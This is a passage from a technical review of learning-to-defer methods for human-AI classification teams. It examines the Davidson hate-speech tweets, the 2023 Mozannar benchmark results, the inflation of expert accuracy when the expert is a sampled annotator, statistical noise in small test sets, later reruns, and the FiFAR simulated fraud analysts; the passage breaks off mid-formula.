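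Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, built the collection to separate hate speech from language that is only offensive. They drew about 25,000 tweets containing words that internet users had identified as hate speech. At least three workers on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing site, labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. Davidson and colleagues treated the majority label as correct and dropped tweets without a majority. According to *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate-speech detectors, 92.0% of the tweets had exactly three annotators and the rest had four to nine. The public version has 24,783 tweets, of which 5.8% are hate speech, 77.4% are offensive and 16.8% are neither.

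Hate speech makes up only 5.8% of the tweets, so system accuracy depends little on how well the team classifies it. A team that got every hate-speech tweet wrong and everything else right would score 94.2%, higher than any score in either deferral experiment.

### An expert whose accuracy depends on dialect

In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag simulated three experts whose accuracy could depend on whether a tweet was in African-American English (AAE). They counted a tweet as AAE if an existing language model estimated the probability of this to be above 0.5. The first expert was set to be 90% accurate on all tweets, the second 75% on AAE tweets and 90% on the others, and the third 90% on AAE tweets and 75% on the others.

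A rejector for such an expert only has to recognise the dialect from a tweet's words and apply a separate confidence threshold to each dialect. With the second expert, the ideal rejector defers an AAE tweet when the classifier's confidence is at most 0.75 and any other tweet when it is at most 0.9.

The classifier was a convolutional network that read each tweet as a sequence of GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. Mozannar and Sontag used five random splits of the tweets, each with 60% for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. They compared $L_{CE}$ with confidence comparison and with an oracle. The oracle combined an ordinary classifier with the ideal rule, and they gave it the expert's true accuracies and each tweet's dialect. The table gives accuracies in percent.

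| | Expert equally accurate on all tweets | Expert less accurate on AAE tweets | Expert less accurate on other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 89.76 | 84.28 | 80.40 |
| Classifier alone | 88.26 | 88.26 | 88.26 |
| $L_{CE}$ ($\alpha=1$) | 93.36 | 92.91 | 90.42 |
| Confidence comparison | 93.22 | 92.42 | 90.60 |
| Oracle | 93.57 | 93.22 | 91.09 |

With the expert who was less accurate on AAE tweets, deferral raised accuracy by more than four points under either method, and $L_{CE}$ was half a point ahead of confidence comparison. The oracle was 0.3 points above $L_{CE}$, and Mozannar and Sontag concluded that both methods were close to the best possible result. $L_{CE}$ led by 0.1 points with the first expert and trailed by 0.2 with the third. The results varied by up to 0.4 points between splits, so none of these differences reliably shows which method is better.

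(The paper's description has the expert guess among all three classes whenever it does not give the correct label. That would make a 90% expert right 93% of the time. The measured 89.76% suggests that the expert always gave a wrong answer in those cases.)

Much of the four-point gain comes from how the expert's mistakes are simulated. As in the CIFAR and X-ray simulations, they are unrelated to how hard a case is, so the classifier can defer its hardest tweets and get answers that are right 75% or 90% of the time.

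Mozannar and Sontag also measured the difference between AAE and other tweets in how often each system wrongly flagged harmless tweets as hateful or offensive. The difference was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.031 for the expert who was equally accurate on both groups, but 0.45 when the two were combined by confidence comparison and 0.294 under $L_{CE}$. A classifier and an expert together can therefore treat the dialects less equally than either does alone. This could happen if the classifier is unsure about the harmless tweets it would wrongly flag in one dialect, and so defers them, but confidently flags such tweets in the other. With the expert who was less accurate on non-AAE tweets, confidence comparison lowered the difference to 0.15.

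### The same tweets with sampled annotators

Mozannar and colleagues included the tweets in their 2023 benchmark. This time the expert was an annotator sampled from the people whose majority vote defined the correct answer.

This expert's accuracy depends on how much people disagree about a tweet. If three people voted and all agreed, the drawn vote is always correct. If they split two to one, it is correct two times in three. Writing $u(x)$ for the probability that the three split, given the text,

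$$e(x)=1-\tfrac13\,u(x).$$

To predict this, a rejector has to identify the tweets people will disagree about. A classifier trained on the majority labels will probably be unsure about many of the same tweets, so its confidence already provides much of the information. That would favour selective prediction, which uses only that confidence.

Selective prediction came first, with a system accuracy of 0.926. The tuned $L_{RS}$ scored 0.924, confidence comparison 0.921, the one-vs-all loss 0.919 and $L_{CE}$ 0.913. Confidence comparison therefore beat $L_{CE}$, whereas $L_{CE}$ had beaten it in the 2020 results for the expert who was less accurate on AAE tweets. The test set is 20% of the corpus, or about 4,960 tweets, so the 0.8-point gap between these two methods is about 40 tweets, and selective prediction's lead over $L_{RS}$ is about ten. Mozannar and colleagues averaged the results over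 five splits but did not report the variation between splits.

The change from a simulated expert to real annotators may have contributed to $L_{CE}$ doing well in 2020 and badly in 2023, but several other things changed too. The 2023 system was a feed-forward network on top of SBERT embeddings, in which a pretrained language model represents each sentence as one list of numbers. It trained for up to 50 passes over the data instead of 15, and on 70% of the tweets instead of 60%. With pretrained sentence features, the two separate networks in confidence comparison need less data to train well, which could remove an advantage that $L_{CE}$ had on CIFAR-10 when training images were scarce. Mozannar and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ on validation data from 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, whereas the 2020 results are for $\alpha=1$. Tuning should help $L_{CE}$ if it has any effect, so it is unlikely to have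 caused the reversal.

The 2020 table is the only comparison in which the expert changed and everything else stayed the same. The order of the two methods also flipped there between two simulated experts, though by less than the variation between splits. Running the public 2023 code with the 2020 expert would separate the expert's effect from the network's.

### An annotator scored against their own vote

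The 2023 design inflates the expert's measured accuracy because the vote drawn as the expert's label also helped decide the correct answer. Changing the loss function cannot correct this.

Suppose three annotators independently answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and the majority answer counts as the truth. An annotator disagrees with the majority only when the other two both give the opposite answer. This happens when the annotator is right and the other two are wrong ($0.8\times0.2^2=0.032$) or when the annotator is wrong and the other two are right ($0.2\times0.8^2=0.128$). Each annotator therefore agrees with the majority $1-0.16=84.0\%$ of the time.

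The majority is right with probability $0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.896$. An outsider who is also right 80% of the time but did not vote agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong, which happens $0.8\times0.896+0.2\times0.104=73.8\%$ of the time. The outsider therefore scores 10.2 points lower than an equally accurate annotator who voted.

The gap comes from the cases where the member's vote decides the majority. The other two annotators disagree with each other 32% of the time, and the majority label is then the member's label. An outsider would disagree with the member in 32% of those cases, so the gap is $0.32\times0.32=0.102$. If each annotator is right with probability $a$, the gap is $[2a(1-a)]^2$.

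Deferral looks more valuable when the expert is a panel member than when the expert is an outsider. Suppose the rejector would defer 300 of 1,000 tweets, and the classifier agrees with the majority on 234 of those 300 (78%). A panel member would agree on 252, so deferring seems to gain 18 tweets, or 1.8 points of system accuracy. An outsider would agree on only about 221, so deferring to that person loses 13 tweets, or 1.3 points. The ideal rule would defer to the member whenever the classifier's chance of matching the majority is below 84.0%, and to the outsider only when it is below 73.8%.

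A classifier as accurate as the annotators still scores lower than a panel member, because its prediction is not one of the votes that set the label. If it is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the annotators' errors, it scores 73.8%, the same as an outside annotator. Deferring every case would then appear to add 10.2 points, although the human and the classifier are equally accurate.

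The gap is also larger on harder questions:

| Each annotator is right | Panel member agrees with majority | Outsider agrees with majority | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.3% | 94.3% | 0.9 |
| 80% | 84.0% | 73.8% | 10.2 |
| 65% | 77.3% | 56.5% | 20.7 |
| 50% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 25.0 |

A rejector mostly sends difficult cases to the expert, so the inflation on deferred cases will usually be larger than the average over the whole dataset. This inflation raises scores more for methods that defer many cases than for methods that defer few, so it could also change their ranking.

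### How large the bias is on these tweets

The vote shares in the 2017 paper allow a rough estimate of how often a sampled annotator matches the majority label in the corpus. All annotators agreed on about two-thirds of the tweets, labelling 1.3% of the corpus as hate speech, 53% as offensive and 11.8% as neither. If the remaining third split two to one, a sampled annotator matches the majority on $\frac23+\frac13\times\frac23=89\%$ of the tweets. Under the same assumption, two people who labelled the same tweet agree only 78% of the time, although CrowdFlower's agreement score for the job was 92%.

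An outsider's score depends on how disagreement is spread across tweets. If annotators vote independently and choose between at most two labels per tweet, the gap ranges from about 5 points, when all tweets are equally difficult, to about 11 points, when every tweet is either completely clear or a coin toss. An outsider from the same crowd would match the majority on between 78% and 84% of the tweets. This range is approximate because 8% of tweets have more than three annotators and there is a third label. It would be too low if people tend to misread tweets in the same way.

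The classifier in the 2020 experiment matched the majority on 88.3% of the tweets on its own, about as often as a panel member and 4 to 10 percentage points more often than an outsider. Deferral could still help with an outsider who did well on the tweets that were hard for the classifier, but the table above suggests that outsiders do worst on such tweets. A social media moderator who receives a deferred post is an outsider in this sense, unless the company later counts the moderator's own decision when it judges the post.

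The bias is probably worst for hate speech. Only about a quarter of the tweets with that label got it unanimously, compared with about 70% in each of the other two classes. If three people chose between two labels by tossing coins, we would also expect a quarter of the tweets with a "hate speech" majority to be unanimous. A sampled annotator still matches the label on about 75% of the hate-speech tweets, while someone who did not help label the tweet might match it on about half.

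### Labels that leave the expert out

The Hugging Face copy of the corpus, *hate speech offensive*, lists the majority label for each tweet and how many people chose each class. Researchers can sample a vote from these counts, as in the 2023 benchmark, but they cannot track one person's labels across tweets because the data has no annotator identifiers. A system therefore cannot learn any individual's strengths from this corpus. The same is true of most uses of the crowd labels on images.

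The vote counts allow one correction, removing the drawn vote before computing the majority. If a tweet has three votes, this leaves two, which disagree in about 22% of draws. Dropping those draws gives an annotator accuracy of about 86%, but it removes many of the ambiguous tweets that a rejector would defer. Breaking the ties at random keeps those tweets and gives an accuracy of 78%, the rate at which two annotators agree.

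Larger panels reduce the problem because a single vote rarely decides the result. In the example with annotators who are 80% accurate, the gap falls from 10.2 points with three annotators to 4.9 with five and 1.5 with nine. Tweets in this corpus have at most nine annotators, and those with nine are a biased sample because the organisers asked more people when the first judgments seemed unreliable.

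New annotators can also serve as outsiders. For *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks (2021)*, three new groups of 20 people labelled 200 posts from this corpus. Comparing their answers with the 2017 majority would give a direct estimate of an outsider's score, though 200 posts are too few to train a rejector. The experiment compared instructions that encourage annotators to use their own views with instructions to apply a single shared view, so part of any disagreement with the 2017 labels would come from the instructions.

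Researchers need annotator identifiers to hold out all of one person's labels. *Dealing with Disagreements (2021)* uses two collections that have them, GoEmotions and the Gab Hate Corpus. The Gab corpus contains 27,665 social media posts labelled by 18 annotators, who averaged about 4,800 posts each. That is enough to train a rejector on one annotator's habits and define the correct answer from the others' votes. But each post has only about three labels, so setting one aside leaves two that may disagree.

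Another option is an adjudicated label, where someone other than the annotators decides the correct answer, ideally without seeing their votes. If the adjudicator were always right, the panel member and the outsider in the example would both correctly score 80%. Davidson and colleagues found signs that adjudication would change some labels. When they read their classifier's apparent errors, they found a few tweets where it had correctly detected hate speech that the annotators seemed to have missed. They also suspected that annotators had skimmed some tweets and reacted to single words. In one case, annotators may have labelled an insult aimed at curiosity as hate speech because they took curiosity for a person.

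## Seven methods on twelve tasks: the 2023 benchmark

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues ran seven methods on twelve tasks, including the tweets with sampled annotators, under one protocol. The methods were the tuned realizable surrogate $L_{RS}$, $L_{CE}$, the one-vs-all loss, selective prediction, confidence comparison, differentiable triage and the mixture of experts. Three of the tasks have a simulated expert and nine have human answers, so we can compare a method's lead over the baselines with simulated experts to its lead with human ones.

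### The datasets and their expert labels

The simulated tasks are two sets of artificial points and the CIFAR-10 task with an expert who knows the first five classes. The human answers come from five datasets:

| Dataset | Cases | Classes | Tasks | Expert label | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 | 10 | 1 | separate from the correct answer | pretrained WideResNet |
| ImageNet-16H | 1,200 | 16 | 4 | separate from the correct answer | pretrained DenseNet121, last layer trained |
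| Tweets | 25,000 | 3 | 1 | sampled annotator, consensus label as the correct answer | small network on sentence embeddings |
| COMPAS | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | separate from the correct answer | linear model |
| NIH chest X-rays | 4,000 | 2 | 4 | sampled annotator, consensus label as the correct answer | DenseNet121, pretrained on X-rays without radiologists' labels |

ImageNet-16H consists of photographs that researchers distorted with noise at four strengths, numbered 80, 95, 110 and 125. People then named the object in each picture. The correct answer is the class of the original photograph, so it doesn't depend on their answers. Each strength is a separate task, so we can compare how the methods perform as the pictures get harder for both people and networks.

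COMPAS is software that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. For a 2018 study of it, Dressel and Farid asked people recruited online to predict from a short description whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. These people had no particular legal training, so they are experts only in a loose sense. The correct answer is whether the defendant did reoffend, according to the records. This is the only one of the five datasets where the answer is an event rather than a fact about an image or a judgment about a text.

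The chest X-rays come from a large US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. Radiologists labelled about 4,000 of them for fracture, pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lung) and nodule or mass. These tasks are the benchmark's closest match to the hospital example that opens the 2023 paper, and they use real radiologists' labels where the 2020 paper used a randomly simulated radiologist. Mozannar and colleagues treat the radiologists' consensus as correct and draw one radiologist's answer at random as the expert label. If that radiologist took part in the consensus, this inflates the expert's measured accuracy, as it does on the tweets.

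None of these datasets has one person's answers for every case. A method can therefore learn what people in general find hard, but not the habits of the particular person who would receive the deferred cases.

### Splits and tuning

Mozannar and colleagues followed the same procedure on every dataset as on the CIFAR-10 task. They made five random 70-10-20 splits into training, validation and test cases, and kept the model from the epoch (pass over the training data) with the best system accuracy on the validation set. On each dataset, they trained all methods with the same learning rate and number of epochs.

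Tuning on the validation set was uneven across methods. $L_{RS}$ had both a weight and a threshold tuned, $L_{CE}$ had only a weight tuned, selective prediction had only a threshold tuned, and confidence comparison and the one-vs-all loss had neither.

Some of these validation sets are very small. The COMPAS set has 100 people, so a score near 67% has a standard error of 4.7 points, and which of 300 epochs scores best is largely a matter of luck. This affects every method, but a method with more settings to choose from has more chances to get a lucky score.

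### The results

The table gives system accuracy in percent, averaged over the five splits. The last column is the accuracy of $L_{RS}$ minus that of selective prediction. That column and the bottom row are not in the paper.

| Task | $L_{RS}$ | $L_{CE}$ | One-vs-all | Selective prediction | Confidence comparison | Triage | Mixture of experts | $L_{RS}$ minus selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
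| Artificial points, perfect solution exists | 97.9 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 88.2 | 91.8 | 87.0 | 99.2 | +9.7 |
| Artificial points, no perfect solution | 87.9 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 79.7 | 83.6 | 77.0 | 77.4 | +8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, expert knows 5 classes | 79.5 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 74.7 | 62.1 | 74.9 | 55.0 | +4.8 |
| COMPAS | 67.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 67.8 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 66.3 | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.9 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 94.9 | 95.3 | +0.3 |
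| Tweets | 92.4 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.6 | 92.1 | 90.6 | 90.7 | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 90.4 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 86.5 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 85.6 | 86.1 | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 80.2 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 80.9 | 79.2 | 75.6 | 76.1 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 75.5 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 65.5 | 60.4 | −0.1 |
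| Pneumothorax | 97.6 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | +0.4 |
| Airspace opacity | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 | +1.4 |
| Mean of the nine human-labelled tasks | 86.5 | 85.4 | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.6 | −0.1 |

On the three simulated tasks, $L_{RS}$ leads selective prediction by 9.7, 8.2 and 4.8 points. On the nine tasks with human labels, the difference ranges from −1.0 to +1.4 points and averages about −0.1. Selective prediction, which does not model where people are accurate, scores best on four of the nine, and $L_{RS}$ on three.

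On the nine human-labelled tasks, the older surrogate, $L_{CE}$, does worse than $L_{RS}$. It trails selective prediction, the simple baseline, on eight of them, by as much as 4.9 points on the noisiest photographs. $L_{RS}$ only matches selective prediction on these tasks.

Of the seven methods, the mixture of experts scores highest on the first simulated task but has the lowest average on the human-labelled tasks. That one simulation would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a method to use with human experts.

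### Why the artificial points favour joint training

Mozannar and colleagues build the artificial points so that a linear classifier and a linear rejector suffice. They draw two random planes, one for the classifier and one for the rejector. The classifier's plane separates the two classes on one side of the rejector's plane. On the other side, the correct answers are chosen at random with equal odds, so no classifier can predict them.

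In the experiment on training-set size, the simulated expert is always right on the side of the plane where labels are random and right 70% of the time on the other side. If each side holds half of the cases, the expert alone gets 85% right and the best linear classifier gets 75%. A team gets 100% if the expert takes the random side and the classifier takes the other.

Selective prediction cannot find that split. A linear classifier is most confident about points far from its own plane, and that distance is little help in telling which side of the rejector's plane a point is on. The method therefore leaves the classifier many points where it can only guess. $L_{RS}$ came close to zero error here with enough data.

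On photographs, a network's confidence is low on blurry or ambiguous images, which are also the images where a competent person's answer is most useful. The artificial points remove this connection, so they test whether a method can find the expert's region when confidence doesn't help. That is a fair test of an optimisation method, but it is unclear how often real tasks lack this connection.

The simulated and human-labelled tasks differ in their models as well as their experts. The simulated ones use linear models and a three-layer network, while most of the human-labelled ones use pretrained networks, so some of the lost lead may come from the better networks. Running the five-class expert on the pretrained WideResNet would separate the two explanations, but the benchmark does not include that combination.

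### Can the small gaps be told from noise?

If a system is right with probability $p$, sampling error gives its score on $n$ test cases a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. On COMPAS, with $p=0.67$ and $n=200$, this is 3.3 percentage points. The table converts each gap into a number of test cases to show how small the gaps are.

| Task | Test cases | Standard error of one score (points) | $L_{RS}$ minus selective prediction (points) | The same gap in test cases |
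|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 200 | 3.3 | −0.8 | 2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 240 | 1.8 | +0.2 | less than 1 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 240 | 2.2 | −1.0 | 2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 240 | 2.6 | −0.7 | 2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 240 | 2.8 | −0.1 | less than 1 |
| Pneumothorax | about 800 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 3 |
| Airspace opacity | about 800 | 1.0 | +1.4 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10H | 2,000 | 0.4 | +0.3 | 6 |
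| Tweets | about 4,960 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 10 |

Only the gap on airspace opacity is larger than one standard error of a single score. But this comparison is too strict, because both methods are tested on the same cases. A hard photograph is hard for both, and when both defer it, they can get the same person's answer. Such cases add to the error of each score but cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other.

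A paired comparison uses only the cases on which exactly one of the two systems is right. If $L_{RS}$ alone is right on $b$ cases and selective prediction alone is right on $c$, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

Suppose that of the 200 people in the COMPAS test set, both systems are right on 125 and wrong on 56, $L_{RS}$ alone is right on 9, and selective prediction alone is right on 10. Selective prediction is then half a point more accurate, and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{19}/200=2.2$ points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of $3.3\times\sqrt2=4.7$ points.

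Even with pairing, most of the gaps remain too small to reach two standard errors. The lead of six images on CIFAR-10H would reach that threshold only if the two systems differed in correctness on at most nine of the 2,000 images, and two separately trained systems that defer different images would probably differ on more. The lead of 11 X-rays on airspace opacity would reach it only if the systems differed on at most about 30 of the 800 images. $L_{RS}$ gets about 70 of these wrong and selective prediction about 81, so they would have to share about 60 errors, which is possible. Checking this requires results for individual cases. The published table has only averages, but the code is public, so anyone could rerun the comparison and count.

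A larger test set would help more than any formula. If two systems differ in correctness on 5% of cases and one is truly one percentage point more accurate, a study needs about 4,000 test cases, which only the tweets provide, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### What the five splits add

The benchmark averages scores over five splits, which reduces the noise somewhat. On COMPAS, the five test sets all come from the same 1,000 people, and any two of them share a fifth of their cases on average. If a system's correctness on a person did not change from one split to the next, averaging would reduce the variance to $\frac15+\frac45\times\frac15=0.36$ of its value, and the standard error from 3.3 points to 2.0. Five independent test sets would divide the standard error by $\sqrt5$, reducing it to 1.5 points.

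Repeating the splits also averages out some of the randomness in training. The spread between splits would be informative too, but Mozannar and colleagues do not report it for these tasks.

However, using more splits does not add new defendants, photographs or annotators, and any two training sets share about 70% of their cases. Agreement across five splits is therefore weaker evidence than agreement across five studies.

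The nine gaps average −0.06 points with a standard deviation of 0.74, so the standard error of the average would be about 0.25 if the tasks were independent. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the four ImageNet-16H tasks use the same photographs. Still, an average lead of a full point on tasks like these looks unlikely, and a lead of five to ten points, as in the simulations, can be ruled out.

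### A parameter that turns $L_{RS}$ into near-selective prediction

The version of $L_{RS}$ in the table has a tuned weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $p_y$ and $p_\perp$ as the network's probabilities for the true class and for deferring, and $m$ as the expert label, the loss is

$$L_{RS}^{\alpha}=-\alpha\log\big(p_y+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,p_\perp\big)-(1-\alpha)\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_\perp}.$$

The second term is ordinary cross-entropy over the classes, computed without the deferral output. Mozannar and colleagues added it because plain $L_{RS}$ can leave the classifier inaccurate on the cases it defers. With the extra term, the classifier still learns from those cases, which helps when data is scarce.

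At $\alpha=0$ only the second term is left, so the network trains as an ordinary classifier and nothing trains the deferral output. Because the method also tunes a threshold on validation data, the result is a classifier that defers when its top score is low, which is nearly selective prediction. In their own sensitivity test, Mozannar and colleagues found that the system behaved like selective prediction at small values of $\alpha$, where the expert was least accurate on the deferred cases. As $\alpha$ approached 1, the system adapted more to the expert.

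The tuned method can therefore stay close to the baseline when modelling the expert does not help. This is sensible in practice, but it makes a tie hard to interpret. $L_{RS}$ may have modelled the annotators and gained nothing from it, or the search may have picked a small $\alpha$ and hardly modelled them. Mozannar and colleagues do not list the values that the search chose for each dataset. Blending in cross-entropy also removes the plain loss's guarantee of finding a perfect solution where one exists.

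### Two X-ray tasks where nobody beat the radiologist

The radiologists labelled four conditions in the X-rays, but the results table includes only two of them. For the other two, fracture and nodule or mass, Mozannar and colleagues show only accuracy-coverage curves in an appendix. No method produced a team more accurate than the radiologist alone on either task, and $L_{RS}$ sent the cases to the radiologist, which is the right decision if the classifier has nothing to add. The table therefore leaves out the two human-labelled tasks where deferral is known to have brought no gain in accuracy.

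Pneumothorax may be a third such task. Four methods all score 97.8% on it, including differentiable triage and the mixture of experts, which are usually the weakest. Those two also tie on airspace opacity, at 89.4%. The tied methods most likely deferred every image, in which case these scores are the radiologist's. The mixture of experts probably did the same on the CIFAR-10 task with the simulated expert, and perhaps on CIFAR-10H, where its score is within a tenth of a point of the average annotator's 95.2%.

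If so, no method beat the radiologist on pneumothorax at its operating point, and $L_{CE}$ was 1.5 points worse than leaving every image to the radiologist. On airspace opacity, $L_{RS}$ would have gained 1.9 points, or about 15 of 800 images.

Accuracy is also a crude measure for rare conditions. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, retrained three of the methods on the same X-ray collection and reported that 3.21% of their training images show a pneumothorax. If the share in the benchmark's test set is similar, a program that always answers "no" would score about 96.8%, higher than $L_{CE}$ and one point below the best methods.

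### The recommendations and the case for joint training

Mozannar and colleagues advise practitioners to try confidence comparison first. They write that it often performs well and beats selective prediction, but in their table selective prediction is ahead on seven of the twelve tasks and on six of the nine with human labels. The advice to start simple still holds up because the average gap between the two on the human-labelled tasks is only 0.3 points, but it is worth running both.

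They also recommend $L_{RS}$ "broadly when optimizing accuracy". The argument for training the classifier and the rejector together is based on model size. Data is expensive because every training case needs both a correct answer and an expert's answer, so datasets are small and models must be small too. Researchers also often train only the last layer of a pretrained network, which is a linear model on fixed features. A small model therefore gains the most from giving up the cases that the expert handles well. Methods that compare confidence never give up these cases. Consistency does not help a small model either, because it only concerns minimisation over all possible functions.

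For the linear case, Mozannar and colleagues developed a method that skips surrogate losses altogether. It minimises the team's training errors directly, as a mixed-integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each training case $i$, let $r_i=1$ if the rejector defers it and $t_i=1$ if the classifier gets it wrong. The team's error on the case is

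$$(1-r_i)\,t_i+r_i\,\mathbb{1}[m_i\neq y_i].$$

The product $(1-r_i)\,t_i$ is not linear, but when both variables are 0 or 1 it equals $\max(0,\,t_i-r_i)$. The program therefore replaces the product with a new variable that must be at least 0 and at least $t_i-r_i$, and minimisation lowers that variable to the larger of the two. One extra constraint, a cap on the sum of the $r_i$, limits the expert's workload. Computing time rises steeply with the number of training cases, so the method suits only small datasets.

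On artificial data with no perfect solution and 1,000 training cases, the lowest possible error was 7.5%. The program had an error of 11.2%, $L_{RS}$ had 17.8%, and $L_{CE}$, the best of the other methods, had 21.4%. In this setting, $L_{RS}$ did better than the older losses but was still about 10 percentage points above the lowest possible error.

Two of the benchmark's tasks with human labels also have limited models and limited data, where joint training should help most. COMPAS has a linear model and 700 training cases, and ImageNet-16H has one trainable layer and 840 training photographs. $L_{RS}$ trailed selective prediction by 0.8 points on COMPAS and by an average of 0.4 points over the four noise levels of ImageNet-16H.

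These are the two smallest test sets, so noise could mask a real advantage of a point or two for joint training. There may also have been little to gain on COMPAS, where all seven methods score between 66.2% and 68.2% and reoffending may be hard for anyone to predict. Even so, the case for joint training still rests on theory and on simulations that Mozannar and colleagues built to contain a region only the expert can handle. These datasets are too small to show whether people's skills form such regions, in a shape that a small model can learn from a few hundred answers.

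### Later reruns

Mao, Mohri and Zhong repeated part of the benchmark in 2024, with the same split proportions and model types and three runs per method. They compared six losses on the tweets, COMPAS and CIFAR-10H, and reported standard deviations between runs, which the 2023 table lacks. Their version of $L_{RS}$ appears to omit $\alpha$. The table shows the lead of $L_{RS}$ over two older losses, in points.

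| | Over $L_{CE}$, 2023 | Over $L_{CE}$, 2024 | Over one-vs-all, 2023 | Over one-vs-all, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | +1.1 | +0.23 | +0.5 | −0.35 |
| COMPAS | +0.2 | −0.33 | −1.2 | −0.33 |
| CIFAR-10H | +0.9 | +0.36 | +0.6 | +0.38 |

In 2024, the lead of $L_{RS}$ over $L_{CE}$ shrank on the tweets and CIFAR-10H and became a deficit on COMPAS. The one-vs-all loss moved ahead on the tweets. The standard deviation of $L_{RS}$ between runs was 0.63 points on the tweets and 2.27 on COMPAS, larger than any of its 2024 gaps on those two datasets. Tuning may explain part of the larger lead in 2023.

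The 2024 experiment was mainly meant to test a new family of losses, which generalises $L_{RS}$ by replacing the logarithm with other decreasing functions, such as $(1-t^q)/q$. Mao, Mohri and Zhong write that their losses beat or match the baselines on all three datasets. The best new loss led the best older one by 0.02 points on the tweets, 0.16 on COMPAS and 0.05 on CIFAR-10H. These gaps amount to about one tweet, a third of a defendant and one image per run, so "match" is more accurate than "beat".

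The losses differed more clearly in coverage than in accuracy. On CIFAR-10H, the new losses kept about 77% of the images for the classifier, compared with 64% to 68% for the older ones, at about the same system accuracy. If this result holds up, the new losses would save annotators about a third of their work, which matters more in practice than a twentieth of a point of accuracy. The experiment did not include selective prediction or confidence comparison, so it does not show whether these simple baselines could have saved as much.

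More recent work has mostly used other datasets. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the realizable losses to several experts and tests them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet, not on the benchmark's human-labelled datasets. The April 2026 comparison by Montreuil and colleagues used human labels only from CIFAR-10H.

Pesenti and colleagues came closer to a rerun in their August 2026 experiments. They trained $L_{RS}$, selective prediction and confidence comparison on the tweets, CIFAR-10H, the pneumothorax X-rays and GalaxyZoo, a set of galaxy images that volunteers sorted by shape. They used several target coverages on the X-rays and 90% on the other three datasets. All three methods had the same target each time, which removes most of the problem of comparing systems that defer different amounts. They studied which classes the methods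 defer, not which method is most accurate.

On the X-rays, all three methods sent about 10% of all images to the expert but deferred far more of those with a pneumothorax, the rare class. $L_{RS}$ deferred 38.1% of them, confidence comparison 46% and selective prediction 48.3%. On the other datasets, Pesenti and colleagues removed training examples of one class step by step. The table gives that class's share of the deferred cases, in percent, before and after the removal.

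| | $L_{RS}$ | Selective prediction | Confidence comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 47.2 → 92.5 | 47.4 → 91.9 | 50.2 → 89.8 |
| GalaxyZoo | 51.3 → 89.7 | 53.2 → 91.2 | 45.9 → 67.4 |
| CIFAR-10H | 5.6 → 29.9 | 6.8 → 27.3 | 6.5 → 33.0 |

$L_{RS}$ stays within three points of selective prediction throughout, while confidence comparison differs more on the galaxies. Two methods can defer the same mix of classes and still choose different images, so this is only indirect evidence, but it fits the ties in the 2023 table. On these datasets, $L_{RS}$ seems to defer mainly what the classifier is unsure about, as selective prediction does by definition, and people's particular strengths seem to influence its choices little.

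## Fraud review with fifty simulated analysts

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) avoids the small size and the gaps of the human-labelled datasets by simulating the experts. The dataset pairs applications to open a bank account, some of them fraudulent, with decisions from 50 simulated fraud analysts. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) tests a deferral method called DeCCaF on teams of nine analysts simulated in much the same way. Most of these researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

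### Why mistakes should depend on the case

Alves and colleagues object that the class-limited expert's skill depends on a single feature, so a method tested on it never has to learn anything more varied. They also reject using a second trained model as the expert, because it usually shares its algorithm and most of its inputs with the classifier and so may agree with it more than a person would.

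Their alternative is instance-dependent noise, in which the program flips the correct answer on each application with a probability that depends on the application's features. They argue that these features determine which cases people find hard.

### From an application to a mistake

Let $y=1$ for a fraudulent application and $y=0$ for a legitimate one, and let $m=1$ mean that the analyst rejects it. A fraud-detection model, the alert model, has already given the application a score. The program computes the analyst's chance of a mistake as follows:

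1. Put the features on a common scale. In the 2024 version, a number becomes its rank among all applications, from $-0.5$ for the lowest to $0.5$ for the highest.
2. Rescale the alert model's score in the same way, so that $M(x)=0$ at the threshold for raising an alert.
3. Multiply each feature by the analyst's weight for it, add the results, and divide by the length of the weight vector:

$$z(x)=\frac{w\cdot x+w_M M(x)}{\sqrt{w\cdot w+w_M^2}}$$

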